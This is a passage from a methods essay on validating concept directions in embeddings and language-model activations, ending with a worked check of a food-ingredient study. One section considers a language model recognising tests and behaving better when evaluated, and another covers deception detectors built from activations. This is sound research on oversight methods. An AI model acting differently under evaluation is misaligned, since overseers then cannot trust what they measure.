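Splitting also can't correct for correlated labels. Suppose that a model represents formality but has no information about politeness, and that the two labels correlate at 0.6. Polite sentences are more often formal, so the "politeness" direction is really a weaker formality direction, and the true cosine between the two directions is 1. Even if the model represents both concepts equally strongly and at right angles, the two differences of means have a cosine of 0.88. Choosing equal numbers of sentences for each of the four combinations of labels solves this by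 making the label correlation zero, which also removes the shared noise on average.

### Testing a cosine with shuffled labels

*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) describes two permutation tests for directions fitted to labelled word lists in two languages. The first tests whether the cosine between the two directions is higher than chance by shuffling the labels within each language and refitting both directions. Shuffling breaks any link between words and labels, so the refitted directions are independent and their cosines average zero.

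Shuffling each set of labels separately makes the test misleading if both directions come from the same items. It destroys the correlation between the two sets of labels, so the shuffled cosines centre on zero, when pure noise would give 0.6. A better test moves each item's two labels together to another item, which keeps the correlation intact.

The second test checks whether the two languages' directions differ. It pools the word lists, repeatedly splits the words at random into two groups of the original sizes, fits a direction to each group, and computes the cosine between the two directions. If the languages' directions really differ, the observed cosine should be lower than nearly all of the cosines from the random splits. This comparison allows for noise without a correction formula. When the lists are long, the directions from a random split nearly coincide, but when the lists are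 short, their cosine can be far below 1.

Both tests can be significant at once, in which case the directions are related but different. A significant result on the first test alone doesn't show that two languages share a direction, because even a cosine of 0.2 can be significant.

### Concept directions and classifier weights

The problem is most severe when two methods estimate the same concept from the same items, because the labels are then identical and their correlation is 1. As the penalty on large weights increases, the direction from logistic regression approaches the difference of means. With a strong penalty, the two directions are nearly the same even if the labels are random.

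Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. Their theory predicts that the average difference between paired words, such as "accept" and "accepts", should align with the weights of a classifier for the same concept. They tested 27 concepts in the Pythia and Llama 2 model families, using word pairs from Park, Choe and Veitch's earlier work, and computed the cosine between each direction and each classifier's weight vector. The cosines were high when both vectors represented the same concept, and the full table was close to the pattern they had predicted.

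In an appendix, they acknowledge that both sets of vectors came from the same word pairs, which could have inflated the diagonal. They repeated the analysis over several random splits, using half of each concept's pairs to estimate the direction and the other half to train the classifier. They also added a baseline classifier trained on shuffled labels. They conclude that the alignment is real, and they found the same qualitative pattern for eight new concepts, such as true versus false. They plot the results but don't state in the accompanying text how far the diagonal fell. Some drop would be expected even if the theory were exactly right, because the two halves have independent noise.

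Splitting the pairs between the two vectors is a more informative check than shuffling only the classifier's labels. With that shuffle, the baseline similarity would be near zero even if both vectors came from the same pairs, because the shuffled labels are uncorrelated with the labels behind the concept direction. So the baseline can't be used to detect inflation from reusing pairs. Shuffling the labels for both vectors, while keeping the pairs the same, would show how large that inflation can get.

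The number of pairs per concept ranges from 4, for pronouns and possessives such as "he" and "his", to 228, for German and Spanish words. Splitting four pairs leaves two for each vector, so the cosine for that concept is very noisy.

Different concepts can also share words. "Accept" is the first word in both accept–accepts and accept–accepted. If two concepts use the same base verbs and all word forms have equal, independent noise, the noise alone gives a cosine of 0.5 between their directions. Splitting each concept's pairs separately doesn't prevent this, because "accept" can be in one half for the first concept and in the other half for the second.

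### Do language models arrange concepts at right angles?

Shared items are also central to a dispute about how language models represent hierarchies. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that pushing a model towards animals in general should not change the odds of a mammal over a bird. Whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals should therefore be at right angles to the animal direction:

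animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

They tested this in the output layer of Gemma-2B, where each of about 256,000 vocabulary entries has a vector of 2,048 numbers. They whitened these vectors and built directions for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. Each direction is similar to the category's average vector minus the average of the whole vocabulary. The cosines between parent directions and child-minus-parent differences were close to zero, as predicted, but only with whitening.

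Critics of an early version found the same right angles for made-up categories of random words, and even for random vectors that didn't come from a trained model. They attributed this to whitening and to the high number of dimensions, which makes random vectors nearly perpendicular.

High dimension isn't enough to explain the result, however. If "mammal" and "animal" were unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between "animal" and "mammal − animal" would be −0.71. The right angle also requires that the child's words belong to the parent. Park and colleagues give the example of a child category with the words dog, sandwich and running, and a parent that adds France, scientist and diamond. Suppose that the six vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular:

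child · parent = 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6
parent · parent = 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6

parent · child equals parent · parent, so parent · (child − parent) is exactly zero. Each of the three shared words is multiplied by itself, as in the example with polite and formal sentences.

### Which words were held out

One objection was that the words in the plots had helped to define the axes, which is true of the plots of animal words. Park and colleagues say they used all the words for several results, including these plots, the heat maps of similarities between categories and a table of interventions.

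For the interventions, they added a direction such as "plant to animal" to the model's internal state. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. As they note, each change is the dot product of the direction with the difference between two word vectors. The 5.1 is therefore an in-sample projection score, although it looks like a test of the model's behaviour.

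Their main test of whether category directions exist did hold out words. They built each direction from 70% of a category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. On their scale, a word in the category should score 1 and any other word 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words' scores fell to about 0.

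Holding out words is essential here because the words used to define a direction pass the test automatically. The average of N random, perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a squared length of 1/N, and its dot product with each vector is also 1/N. Dividing the dot product by the squared length therefore gives each vector a score of exactly 1.

The split may still have leaked. The categories include plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and Park and colleagues do not mention keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split. Their shuffled baseline can't detect such a leak, because shuffling also removes the similarity between "dog" and "dogs". In the study of Pythia's output layer described earlier, keeping word forms together lowered accuracy only modestly for most categories, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole result.

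### What the baselines rule out

For the right angles, Park and colleagues used two baselines:

| Baseline | Result with all words | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A random category in place of the parent | Far from zero | Whether high dimension alone gives right angles |
| Vectors shuffled among words | Close to zero | Whether shared words alone give right angles |

In the second baseline, meaningless categories also produced right angles, which confirms part of the critics' case. Park and colleagues then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that a child's words were no longer all in its parent's sample. The real vectors stayed close to perpendicular, but the cosines between the shuffled ones moved away from zero. Park and colleagues describe a cosine of −0.2 as far from trivial in a space with so many dimensions.

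The sampling produces a value of this size. For random vectors, child · parent is now only 70% of parent · parent, because the parent's sample contains 70% of the child's sampled words. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, the expected cosine is about −0.24. The real vectors do not show this shift because what the words in a real category have in common outweighs the noise. Shared sampling noise therefore does not explain the right angles in the real data.

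The samples still overlap, and the parent's estimate appears twice in the formula. A cleaner test would use three separate sets of words, one for the child and one for each appearance of the parent.

Even that test would not show that the hierarchy has to be meaningful. A parent category could merge animals, tools and colours. If the three groups are equally large and their average vectors are perpendicular and equally long, child · parent again equals parent · parent. The arithmetic is the same as for the six words, with categories in place of words, so holding out words makes no difference. Neither baseline covers this case, but merging unrelated WordNet categories into artificial parents would test it.

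### An explanation from word co-occurrence

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) asked whether the pattern requires anything specific to language models. They found that the tendency of two words to occur near each other in Wikipedia text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet's hierarchy. They built artificial word vectors using only the curve fitted to this decline and applied Park and colleagues' procedure to them, including the separate 70% samples.

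The artificial vectors gave nearly the same result as Gemma's. Even without noise in the vectors, the differences between child and parent were close to, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent. When Nava and Wyart shuffled which parent belonged to which child, the cosines moved well away from zero for both kinds of vectors.

The shuffled-parent baseline has the same limitation as Park and colleagues' random parents, because a wrong parent gives a strongly negative cosine whenever unrelated categories are roughly perpendicular. The artificial vectors are the stronger evidence because they reproduce the pattern even though they come from a simple rule about distance in a hierarchy, with no language model involved. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real but need not come from a mechanism that a model developed for handling hierarchies. Their theory applies directly only to simple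 word embeddings, and they leave open how training a large language model leads to the same arrangement.

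## What a held-out score does not show

Held-out items come from the same data set as the training items and have the same biases. Suppose that 90% of the positive sentences come from hymns and 90% of the negative ones from novels. Suppose also that the embeddings separate hymns from novels perfectly but contain no information about sentiment. The difference of means then points from novels to hymns. In 81% of positive–negative pairs, the positive sentence is from a hymn and the negative one is from a novel, so the direction ranks them correctly. In another 18%, both sentences come from the same kind of text, and the direction ranks half of these pairs correctly by chance. The held-out AUC is therefore 0.90.

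Genre is a confound here, a feature that varies with the label but isn't part of the concept. The safeguards described so far don't detect it. The AUC would still be 0.90 with a million sentences, and a permutation null would give a tiny p-value. The same direction would score 0.50 in a corpus where genre and sentiment are unrelated, and 0.10 if the novels were the cheerful texts.

*Position* (2026) tested published deception detectors on honest texts that kept typical surface features of deceptive ones. The detectors, which are linear classifiers trained on a language model's activations, often gave false alarms, for example on harmless sarcasm.

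### One concept, 36 framings

A language model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than in normal use. To look for this recognition, researchers build a difference-of-means direction from prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. They then check how well the direction separates 400 other prompts, labelled "testing" or "deployment". The usual score is the largest distance between the AUC and 0.5 across the model's layers. It ranges from 0 to 0.5 and does not depend on which group ranks higher. Researchers have used it to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

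*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined how much this score depends on prompt wording. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then used the same tasks with each. For example, one evaluation framing states that human supervisors are watching the session, and one ordinary framing states that the model is halfway through a job for a user. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary one gives 36 directions per model, all for the same concept.

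In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Noël found that the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across 36 pairs of framings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. When the framing about supervisors stayed the same and only the description of ordinary use changed, the correlation went from +0.94 to −0.82. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) had reported correlations with opposite signs, and both values lie within Noël's range.

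A correlation across four models could easily be noise. But when Noël randomly split the test prompts in half and computed each pair's slope against model size in each half, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78. The slope therefore depends much more on the framing than on which test prompts are used.

The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. A researcher who used only one pair and compared directions across folds would have found almost perfect agreement.

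Noël then divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Differences between the models explained 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and framing explained much more, which means that the ranking of the models depends on the framing. Noël's reliability coefficient, which would be 1 if a comparison of models reflected only stable differences between them, was 0.018 with one pair of framings. It would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited test prompts, but to 0.541 with unlimited framings.

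Noël estimates that about nine pairs of framings would reach the conventional standard of 0.80 if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest. With the smaller differences Noël measured, no number of framings would be enough.

Results also depend on technical details that published descriptions do not specify, such as which layers to search and how the prompt file marks line breaks. When Noël added 12 plausible versions of the procedure to the analysis, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

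### Word counts and directions without content

The 400 test prompts also contain a confound, because the "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two sets with a held-out AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" predicted "testing", while "write" and "me" predicted "deployment".

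The result means that any direction related to a prompt's format can score well. Noël does not conclude that word counts work better than the concept directions, since the classifier learned from labelled prompts of the same kind, whereas the directions came from separate prompts.

Noël used Manek's published data to test how well a meaningless direction scores. Manek's direction is the average difference between 204 pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer letter. Noël randomly flipped the signs of these differences and averaged them again, which removes the direction's meaning but keeps the rest of the procedure the same. Across four models and two prompt formats, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

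One model scored more than two standard deviations above its meaningless directions in the first format only, and two other models did so in the second format only.

The meaningless directions score so well partly because the procedure picks the best layer and accepts either sign. The two groups of prompts also differ in so many ways that almost any line captures some of the difference. On a random line, the average squared d is about

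‖δ‖² / tr Σ

From this formula, Noël predicts an average AUC of 0.57 at a single layer, close to the measured 0.60.

Manek also reported that the best layer's relative depth changes with model size. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer's position varied by a median of 26% of the network's depth, and by as much as 83%, because many layers score almost equally well. The relative depth may still change with model size, but this method is too imprecise to show it.

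Chaudhary and colleagues' main result, a correlation of 0.600 between score and model size across 15 models, held up better. Noël estimated how much each score gained from choosing the best layer and subtracted that amount, which lowered the correlation only to 0.561. Selection bias therefore doesn't explain the trend. The trend could still depend on the framing, however. Noël could not repeat the check with meaningless directions because that would have required the original prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

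Noël's 0.8% comes from only four models in one family. In the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families, the sign of the correlation again depended on the framing, but most framings (up to 83%) gave a positive correlation. The reliability coefficient varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. Noël also designed the framings for this experiment, so they may vary more than those other researchers would write. Models may well recognise evaluations even if this score measures that recognition badly.

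### Truth directions that reverse on negated statements

Sometimes a confound matches the label perfectly. An affirmative statement such as "The Sun is a star" is true exactly when the description fits the subject. But "The Sun is not a planet" is true even though "planet" doesn't fit the Sun. A direction built only from affirmative statements could therefore track either truth or whether the description fits the subject, and testing it on held-out affirmative statements can't show which.

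Vicidomini built a truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its held-out AUC was 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked a false negated statement above a true one about 92% of the time.

The experiment used a design from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, who had explained why such reversals happen. They approximate the activations for a statement as

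activation ≈ topic average + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The coefficient of t_P is τp, which is +1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed.

True and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so affirmative data can never separate the two vectors. Negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). Along the affirmative direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

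(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The order reverses whenever t_P is longer than t_G. Vicidomini found a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated directions. If those two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

Adding the affirmative and negated directions cancels t_P and gives a general direction, which had an AUC of 0.954 on held-out negated statements. The model therefore did represent whether these statements were true, despite the AUC of 0.079. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one fixed direction under all conditions, and reporting its score alongside those of directions refitted for each condition, before concluding that a model's representation has changed.

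How well a direction generalises also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained classifiers on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. More capable models had more consistent truth directions, though the study counts any AUC above 0.5 as successful generalisation.

A direction that handles negation can still fail in other settings. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that truth directions generalized well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to other formats. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly on chats.

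### Sentiment directions that carry over

Sentiment directions have done much better on new kinds of text. In their follow-up study, Lyngbaek and colleagues built a direction from each of three corpora, tested it on the other two, and scored it by Spearman correlation with people's ratings.

| Test corpus | Direction from the same corpus, five folds | Directions from the other two corpora |
|---|---|---|
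| Literary texts and hymns, 1798–1965 | 0.66 | 0.65 and 0.64 |
| EmoBank: letters, blogs, news, fiction and other texts | 0.71 | 0.67 and 0.66 |
| Facebook posts | 0.70 | 0.66 and 0.66 |

Scores fell by between 0.01 and 0.05 on moving to another corpus. This is good evidence against confounds specific to one corpus. For example, a direction that separated hymns from novels should be of little use on Facebook posts.

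Some individual losses were larger than the averages suggest. On the essays in EmoBank, the Facebook direction scored 0.55, compared with 0.63 for EmoBank's own direction (an in-sample score). A confound shared by all three corpora could also survive the transfer. For example, if negative sentences contain "not" more often in every corpus, a direction that partly detects "not" will work in every corpus. The study used only one embedding model and two related languages, English and Danish.

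The sentiment result may not extend to other concepts. For arousal, the intensity of an emotion, the score on EmoBank was only 0.42 in-sample and 0.36 with five-fold cross-validation.

### Embedding models trained on the test data

An embedding model can learn from the test items before the researcher divides them into folds. Suppose its developer trained it on the same sentences and labels that the researcher uses, and this moved each sentence's projection 0.05 towards the correct end. If the standard deviation within each class is 0.1, this shift alone gives a d of 1 and an AUC of 0.76, even if the model separates new sentences no better than chance. Cross-validation doesn't remove the effect, because each test sentence's label has already influenced its embedding.

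Training on other labelled texts from the same source is less serious. The held-out score can still be right for new texts from that source but too high for texts from elsewhere. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) reports that this is usual for the search-oriented embedding models it evaluates, which mostly train on the training portions of benchmark data sets and not on the test labels.

The best-known leaderboard for embedding models, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), gives each model a "zero-shot score":

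z = 1 − (benchmark data sets the model trained on) / (all data sets in the benchmark)

In *Maintaining MTEB*, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) report that e5-mistral-7b-instruct trained on about one in twenty of the data sets, which gives it a score of 95%. They also found that the top models on the older English benchmark ranked highest because they had trained on benchmark tasks.

The leaderboard originally showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data, so a developer could keep a model visible by not disclosing its training data. The maintainers dropped this filter after users complained that it penalized developers for being honest about their training data. The rebuilt leaderboard shows whether a model trained on benchmark data, according to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*. But the score is an average over a whole benchmark,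 so a researcher testing a concept direction still has to check whether the model trained on their own data set.

Even a complete list of the developer's own training data may not be enough to rule out leakage, because many embedding models are built from existing language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some publicly available base models could reproduce complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these items changed the ranking of the models.

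Private test data offers better protection. In 2025, Hugging Face launched the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB) with both public and private data sets. Its announcement, *Introducing RTEB*, explains that overlap between training and test sources can inflate a model's public scores. A much lower private score is therefore a warning sign. However, according to MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page, the maintainers have temporarily removed the private score column.

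Without private data, evaluators often have to infer contamination from the scores themselves, but a model can also score higher because it is better. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) treats one Google embedding model's lead of more than 0.1 in recall over its competitors as a sign that it may have trained on data close to the test set.

Rewriting the test texts makes it harder for a model to benefit from familiar wording. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) used a language model to paraphrase, shorten, expand and translate benchmark texts. Scores on the English data sets fell by 8.4 points on average, and the top-ranked model fell to fourth place. Without the translations, the average drop was 4.6 points. Familiarity with the original texts could explain some of these drops, but so could difficulty with the new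 style or length.

Varying the prompts can help separate contamination from other causes. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen models from their main analysis because the small ones scored unusually high, and they cited reports of contamination. Noël argues that contamination should show up under any framing. In Noël's data, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones under only 18 of the 36 pairs of framings, so high scores under one framing can't establish contamination.

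### Labels that share the embeddings' mistakes

Researchers increasingly use language models to label items. If the labelling model and the embedding model learned from similar texts, they may share the same mistakes. For example, if many websites wrongly describe a food as rich in iron, its label and its projection could both be too high. Their agreement would then reflect what people write about the food, not how much iron it contains.

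Even with good labels, a direction can have a positive held-out score when its projections are uncorrelated with the truth. Suppose a language model's labels correlate at 0.8 with the truth and the rest of their variation is error. The errors then correlate with the labels at √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. If an embedding model's projections correlate at 0.6 with those errors but not at all with the truth, they will correlate with the labels at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which would be the held-out score.

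Using several language models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. ZeroEntropy's *Beyond Binary* describes how models from OpenAI, xAI and Google produced new relevance labels for 28 MTEB data sets. The three models' labels correlated at 0.7 to 0.8, which the company takes as evidence that they reflect real relevance and not the biases of particular models. The agreement makes errors peculiar to one model less likely, but all three could have learned the same error from similar texts.

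Labels that share sources with the embeddings may be harmless if a researcher wants to know whether embeddings reflect common beliefs about food, but a question about the food itself needs labels from somewhere else.

### Tests for each problem

Researchers can check for surface confounds by running the same folds with word counts, text length or text source in place of the embeddings. If this baseline scores nearly as well, they need test items on which the surface features are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used both checks on classifiers that predict which capabilities a request requires. The table shows how often the classifiers got every part of the prediction right.

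| Input to the classifier | Ordinary requests | Requests with misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The activations contain information beyond the wording, since their lead over word counts grows from 11 to 22 points. But the 94.0% score greatly overstates how well the classifier works when the wording is misleading.

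Holding out whole topics prevents a direction from relying on features that track truth within a single topic. Bürger and colleagues found signs of such features. After they removed both of their truth directions from the activations, a classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities. They also compared logistic regression with their own method, which estimates t_G separately from t_P:

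| Test | Their method | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% |

The two methods did equally well on unseen topics but differed by 16 points on the role-play, in which, for example, an estate agent hides a termite problem. The role-play test used only 104 replies, but the gap is large. The unseen topics used the same kinds of sentences as the training data, so they couldn't reveal the difference. It is best to hold out data in which the suspected confound is absent or reversed.

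A method that works on one test set unlike its training data may not work on another. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, developed a method for finding a gender direction in the language model GPT-J. The method was trained on simple English sentences and also worked on harder ones and on French. Fabien later reported that it worked much less well on ordinary web text with swapped names and pronouns.

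When a direction comes from prompts, researchers should write several versions of both sides of the contrast before looking at any scores. Noël recommends reporting the score for every version, along with the scores that meaningless directions get under the same procedure. An average alone would hide how much the result depends on the wording.

If the labels come from a language model, the researcher can address this by obtaining independent labels for at least a random sample of items, from human raters or physical measurements. Laboratory measurements exist for some properties in the food-ingredient study. The researcher can then put both sets of labels on the same scale, subtract the independent label from the language model's label, and correlate the difference with the held-out projections. If the projections share none of the language model's errors, this correlation should be close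 to zero. In the invented example above, it would be 0.6.

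## A worked check of a published analysis: food-ingredient embeddings

Radzikowski and Chen's study of food ingredients reports both in-sample and held-out scores and describes each step of its cross-validation, so readers can check most of its claims from the published numbers alone.

The embeddings come from *FlavorGraph* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a network of 6,653 ingredients and 1,561 flavour compounds. It links ingredients that often occur together in a million recipes. Chemistry databases supplied the links between 416 of the ingredients and their flavour compounds. A program took random walks through the network and learned an embedding of 300 numbers for each ingredient, so that ingredients with similar neighbours on the walks got similar embeddings. Word embeddings are often trained the same way, with sentences in place of walks and words in place of ingredients. Radzikowski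 and Chen use a concept direction to rank foods from no umami to very high umami, as Grand and colleagues used one in word embeddings to rank animals from small to large.

The raw ingredient list includes aluminium foil, bleach and 138 kinds of beef, so Radzikowski and Chen used a language model and a human editor to reduce it to 1,032 ingredients. They averaged the embeddings of the entries they merged. A language model also supplied the labels for taste, texture, chilli heat, climate zone and degree of processing. For nutrients, they used laboratory measurements from the US Department of Agriculture, which they could match to 712 of the ingredients.

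### The procedure

The cross-validation has four steps:

1. Shuffle the ingredients and deal them into ten folds.
2. Build a difference-of-means direction from nine of the folds. The poles are "none" and "very high" for tastes, the first and last of four levels for processing, and the lowest and highest thirds for heat, latitude and nutrients. Yes-or-no labels supply their own two groups.
3. Project the ingredients in the tenth fold onto this direction and score them, with Spearman correlation for ordered labels and Cohen's d for yes-or-no labels.
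4. Do the same for the other nine folds, repeat everything with 19 new shuffles, and average the 200 scores.

This procedure follows most of the advice in the earlier sections. It never uses an ingredient to define the direction that ranks it, it sets the boundaries of the nutrient thirds from each training set alone, and it computes correlations over all held-out ingredients, including those between the poles.

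However, the folds can separate related ingredients. In a separate analysis, Radzikowski and Chen compared 94 pairs, each made up of an ingredient and a processed form of it. The average cosine within a pair was 0.54, nearly twice that of random pairs, and above 0.70 for operations such as juicing and zesting. If a sour fruit is in the training set and its juice is in the test fold, the fruit pulls the direction towards the juice and raises the juice's score. For degree of processing, an ingredient and its product often have different labels, so the same leak can lower the score. The pairs include at most 188 of the 1,032 ingredients, so the effect is probably small, but keeping each base ingredient and its products in one fold would prevent this leak.

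### Why some scores fall more than others

These are the Spearman correlations. The last column gives in-sample scores for the raw list, which matter for a later claim.

| Property | Cleaned ingredients | In-sample | Held-out | Raw list, in-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli heat | 57 | 0.757 | 0.20 | 0.522 |
| Latitude of climate zone | 509 | 0.572 | 0.48 | 0.418 |
| Umami | 1,032 | 0.499 | 0.48 | 0.390 |
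| Protein | 712 | 0.473 | 0.40 | 0.304 |
| Carbohydrates | 712 | 0.471 | 0.42 | 0.339 |
| Energy | 712 | 0.469 | 0.40 | 0.308 |
| Fibre | 670 | 0.443 | 0.37 | 0.272 |
| Fat | 712 | 0.441 | 0.34 | 0.214 |
| Viscosity | 285 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Saltiness | 1,032 | 0.400 | 0.38 | 0.252 |
| Sweetness | 1,032 | 0.387 | 0.37 | 0.363 |
| Degree of processing | 1,032 | 0.374 | 0.35 | 0.386 |

The number of labelled ingredients explains part of the pattern. Shrinkage is about 0.02 for properties with labels for all 1,032 ingredients, 0.05 to 0.10 for those with labels for 285 to 712, and 0.56 for chilli heat, which has only 57.

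The share of scored items used to define the direction also matters. For nutrients, two thirds of the ingredients belong to one pole or the other, and each shifts its own projection towards the correct end. For umami, the ingredients graded low, moderate or high don't help define the direction, so they are new items even in the in-sample analysis. The "none" group is probably large, so each member would have little influence. Only the "very high" ingredients can shift their own projections much, and there are probably few of them among the 1,032.

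Small shrinkage therefore doesn't prove that the umami direction is accurate. If few ingredients are graded "very high", their centroid is noisy, and the noise lowers the score of all the ingredients in between, both in-sample and held-out.

For the yes-or-no labels, every ingredient helps define the direction. Dividing the in-sample d by the held-out d gives a rough estimate of the inflation factor introduced earlier. This estimate is slightly too high because the held-out directions come from only 90% of the ingredients.

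| Property | In-sample d | Held-out d | Inflation factor | Raw list, in-sample d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness | 1.26 | 0.84 | 1.50 | 0.59 |
| Moisture | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.63 |
| Fattiness | 1.02 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 0.48 |
| Crunchiness | 0.93 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 0.48 |
| Bitterness | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Sourness | 0.84 | 0.58 | 1.45 | 0.62 |
| Chewiness | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.32 | 0.52 |

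A factor of 1.57 means about 36% of the squared length of the bitterness arrow is noise, compared with about 15% for moisture. Rare labels are a likely reason, since the smaller group largely determines the inflation. Of 19 example ingredients that Radzikowski and Chen list, 12 are labelled moist, four bitter, four hard and one sour. They chose these examples by hand, so the proportions are only suggestive. Moisture is also the best separated of the seven properties on held-out items, and when the true difference is larger, the same amount of noise is a smaller share of the squared length.

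If the projections are normally distributed, the held-out d of 0.58 means a bitter ingredient outranks a non-bitter one about 66% of the time, compared with 74% for the in-sample d.

### Chilli heat

Chilli heat has the highest in-sample score of the twelve properties in the table of correlations and the lowest score on held-out ingredients. Radzikowski and Chen attribute the fall partly to noise. Each test fold has five or six of the 57 spicy ingredients, and the 200 fold scores had a standard deviation of 0.43. They conclude that the true value probably lies between 0.20 and 0.76.

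Folds this small are certainly noisy, but random noise raises some fold scores and lowers others, and most of this cancels in the average.

Spearman's correlation is biased towards zero in small samples, and this bias does not cancel, but it is far too weak to explain the fall. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (De Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016) gives an example with normally distributed data in which the true value is 0.786 and samples of five average 0.688. By the same formula, a true correlation of 0.757 would average about 0.67 in folds of this size, so the small folds account for about 0.09 of the fall of 0.56. Working backwards, an average of 0.20 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 in a large sample, close to the bottom of the range that Radzikowski and Chen suggest.

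Most of the fall comes from the direction itself. Each pole contains only 19 ingredients, so c in the earlier formula for meaningless labels is 1/19 + 1/19, or 0.105. If the middle third stays halfway between the poles and the projections are bell-shaped, the formula gives the following in-sample Spearman correlations when the embeddings contain no information about the property:

| Effective dimension | 57 items | 285 items | 712 items |
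|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 94 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

If the effective dimension were 94, random heat labels would typically score as high as the real ones did. In a second *Epicure* paper, Radzikowski and Chen trained three new sets of 300-dimensional ingredient embeddings and measured effective dimensions of 94, 174 and 183. FlavorGraph's embeddings may have a different effective dimension, and chillies may vary in fewer ways than food in general. But even with an effective dimension of 50, most of the 0.757 could be noise.

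The held-out average is uncertain too. Dividing 0.43 by √200 gives a standard error of 0.03, but this treats the 200 scores as independent when they all come from the same 57 ingredients. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 items and 1,000 dimensions, intervals that ignored this kind of dependence missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The correction for overlapping training sets from an earlier section gives a standard error of

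0.43 × √(1/200 + 1/9) ≈ 0.15

and a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.49. So the embeddings may contain some information about chilli heat, but 57 ingredients are too few to tell.

### Do all the dimensions survive?

According to both the abstract and the conclusion of the study, all of its dimensions survive ten-fold cross-validation. Chilli heat survives if that only requires an average above zero, but not if it requires reasonable evidence that the direction works on new ingredients.

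The claim holds up well for the rest. The study counts fifteen dimensions: eight for taste, heat, climate and processing, six for texture, and one for cuisine. Thirteen have a held-out correlation of at least 0.35 or a held-out d of at least 0.58, each measured on hundreds of ingredients. The five nutrients, which are not among the fifteen, range from 0.34 to 0.42.

For sourness and bitterness, however, only the yes-or-no version survives. The five-level grades of the same tastes had held-out correlations of −0.04 and 0.01.

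The study gives no cross-validated score for cuisine. Its evidence is that, on average across seven regional cuisines, 43% of an ingredient's ten nearest neighbours belong to the same cuisine. This measure doesn't use a direction, so it avoids the problem of items helping to define the direction that ranks them. It is good evidence that ingredients cluster by cuisine.

The published p-values are less helpful than the held-out scores. For protein, Radzikowski and Chen report p = 6.8 × 10⁻⁴¹, which matches an ordinary correlation test with 712 items. That test assumes someone fixed the direction before looking at the protein values. With an effective dimension of 50, meaningless labels would score about 0.24, and the ordinary test would give them a p-value below one in a billion. The held-out correlation of 0.40 is much better evidence that the embeddings contain information about protein.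 A permutation test that rebuilds the direction after every shuffle would give a usable p-value.

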